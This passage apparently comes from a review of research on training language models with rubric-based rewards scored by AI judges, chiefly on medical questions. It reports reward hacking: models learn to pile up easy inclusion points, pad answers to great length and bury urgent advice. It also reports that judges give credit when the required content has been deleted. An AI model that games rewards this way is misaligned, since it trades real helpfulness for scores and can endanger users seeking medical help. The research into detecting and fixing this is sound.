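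They then took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. When the deletion removed only generic statements, the two judges gave credit 93% and 95% of the time. Some of the original answers may not have deserved credit, so the judges would probably miss fewer deletions in answers that did. Even so, a model trained with such a judge gains little reward by keeping the content that the criterion requires.

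### A good judge with an incomplete list

A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without them.

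The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal can't be due to one group being worse at judging. Their separate ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, suggest why the verdicts reversed.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the answers improved only on the kind of criteria that carried most of the weight. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

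This imbalance is hard to avoid because someone who writes a rubric can list ten facts that a good answer should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, though, and the researchers trained just one model in each setting.

### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how the criteria are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, and repeated the training three times. They measured the results in two ways. **Coverage** is the HealthBench score under the detailed criteria written for each conversation, the figure most studies report. **Appropriateness** is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the training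 never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. When the researchers repeated the training and tested every 50 steps, most of the fall in appropriateness had happened by the first test.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it gave a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. A worried parent might well stop reading before finding out whether to go to hospital.

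Physicians wrote these criteria, but an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. In a separate test, its verdicts matched physicians' nearly as well as physicians matched one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on HealthBench's measure of agreement). The researchers also had two other models score the answers.

| AI judge | Appropriateness before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
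| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Scores fell under all three judges, but by such different amounts that the 28-point drop shouldn't be taken literally. Doubao-lite, which showed the smallest drop, belongs to the same family as the judge used in training and may share its weaknesses. When the medical answers were compared without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of the pairs where its preference was consistent, and GPT did so in 94%.

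### How easy points make up for a missed decision

When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Before any training, the researchers measured this by making small changes to the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Change to the answer | Change in reward |
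|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than one point, while mentioning something relevant once raised it by seven, so a model that did both would score higher.

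The remedy they tested is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. For a group *k*, let

s_k = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each *c* is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. (If a criterion describes something to avoid, *c* is 1 when the answer avoids it.) The group's weight W_k is the sum of its criteria's weights, and the reward is

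(W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

One rubric used in training is for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Four of its 32 criteria are enough to show the difference. The weights are real, but the grouping is simplified.

| Criterion | Weight | Group | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | Safety | Yes | No |
| Doesn't claim a single certain diagnosis | 9 | Safety | Yes | Yes |
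| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | Background | No | Yes |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common | 7 | Background | No | Yes |

Answer A is short and tells the patient which symptoms need urgent care. Answer B repeats what the patient said and explains whiplash, but gives no warning signs. If the points are simply added, A gets 19/34, or 0.56, and B gets 24/34, or 0.71, so training would favor B. If the criteria are scored in groups, A still gets 19/34, but B loses all the points in the safety group and gets 15/34, or 0.44.

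Grouping also changes how much an addition raises the reward. If B listed the warning signs, its reward would rise by 10/34 under the sum and by 19/34 under the grouped rule. But an answer can still make up for a missed group by earning credit for others. Putting all the criteria into one group would prevent that, but then most answers would score zero. When the researchers tried a single group, all eight answers to a question got the same reward about two thirds of the time, and in those cases the model had nothing to learn from.

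### How much the different rewards recovered

The researchers also tested several other explanations for the decline. The table shows the main results for medicine.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with triple weight for critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
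| Sum, with one added criterion on relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were barely more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Giving critical criteria more weight didn't help either, perhaps because many points were still easy to get.

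Grouping the criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered 10.7 points, or 38%. This is the simplest remedy, and the result agrees with the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A judge who gives one score can decide that five trivial points don't make up for a missing referral.

The last row shows the researchers' own method, in which a language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that makes it fail, such as presenting an urgent case as not urgent. In medicine, this did no better than a single overall score, but in science it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for a single score or simple grouping. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well in medicine as all-or-nothing credit, so the all-or-nothing rule may matter less than judging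 related criteria together.

None of these methods got back to the untrained model's 54.1. Adding a single criterion, on whether the answer stayed on the question and suited the person asking, recovered nearly as much as grouping did. That fits the explanation of Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame what the rubric leaves out. But the new criterion covers much the same ground as the physicians' test, so the result may overstate how easily developers could fill such gaps in practice. Still, both the list of criteria and the method of adding up the scores seem to have contributed to the drop.

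Another way to limit the damage is to penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior. A strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, because the model had changed very little. This resembles the fixed wage in the builder example, which protects the unmeasured work by giving up the incentive.

The same kind of rubric did not cause this damage when it was used to select examples. When the researchers trained the original model to imitate a published set of answers, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Most of the improvement may be due to the answers themselves, but the result suggests that choosing among existing answers by rubric is safer than having a model search for whatever scores highest.

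### Differences between medicine, science, conversation and writing

The researchers trained separate models for four kinds of task. To compare them, they used four general criteria for every task: addressing the main request first, suiting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The medical figures therefore differ slightly from the earlier ones.

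| Task | Score before training | Change with a weighted sum | Change with rewritten groups | Reward for only naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

In medicine, a model could earn points just by naming a symptom or a test. Science criteria more often required the model to work something out, such as the minimum energy for a reaction between particles. In 195 of 300 cases, naming something did not change the reward. But adding correct, relevant material that was unrequested raised the reward in all four kinds of task, so the science answers also became less focused.

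It isn't clear that the science answers got worse overall. When DeepSeek compared them without a rubric, it preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because its answers were more complete. But GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference. A student who wants a full explanation and a researcher who wants one number might disagree in the same way.

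The rubrics also differed. Those for science averaged about 7.5 criteria, including penalties, while the others had around 30 and no penalties. The study covered only four kinds of task, so it can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design.

### Why writing improved

Sadler's objections to preset criteria seem strongest for writing, yet writing was the only task that improved. The researchers reached no conclusion about why. They suspected that a writing model might work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but when they compared equal amounts of added material, its position made little difference.

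The untrained model's writing may have had more obvious faults to fix, since it started with the lowest score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, distinguish creative qualities, which have no right answer, from faults a judge can identify, such as repetition, factual errors and ignoring the request. Training on a rubric could remove many of these faults without making the writing more original. Extra detail that would be a nuisance in an answer about a feverish baby may also be welcome in a story or a report.

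The general criteria are also a poor measure of literary quality, because a story can address the request, avoid repetition and still be dull. But they aren't the only evidence of improvement. When the two AI judges compared pieces of writing without a rubric, they almost never chose the untrained model's. Both judges may favor elaborate prose, so it would help to know what human readers thought.

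In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories soon stopped improving. GPT-5.2 rated them better than the original model's stories 57.5% of the time. This suggests that a fixed rubric produces real but limited gains, at least in fiction.

Their own method compares stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion and give it half the total weight, while the older ones share the rest. Once all the stories use the same trick, it no longer raises their rewards, because they are scored only against each other. Each new criterion also shifts training toward something the model hasn't yet been trained to do.

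GPT-5.2 chose these stories over the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, and human judges did so in 70.5%. In medicine, the method raised the full HealthBench score by 14.6% and the score on the physicians' agreed criteria by 25.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used different judges and training conditions. But the improvement on the physicians' criteria shows that training on explicit criteria doesn't have to make medical answers less appropriate.
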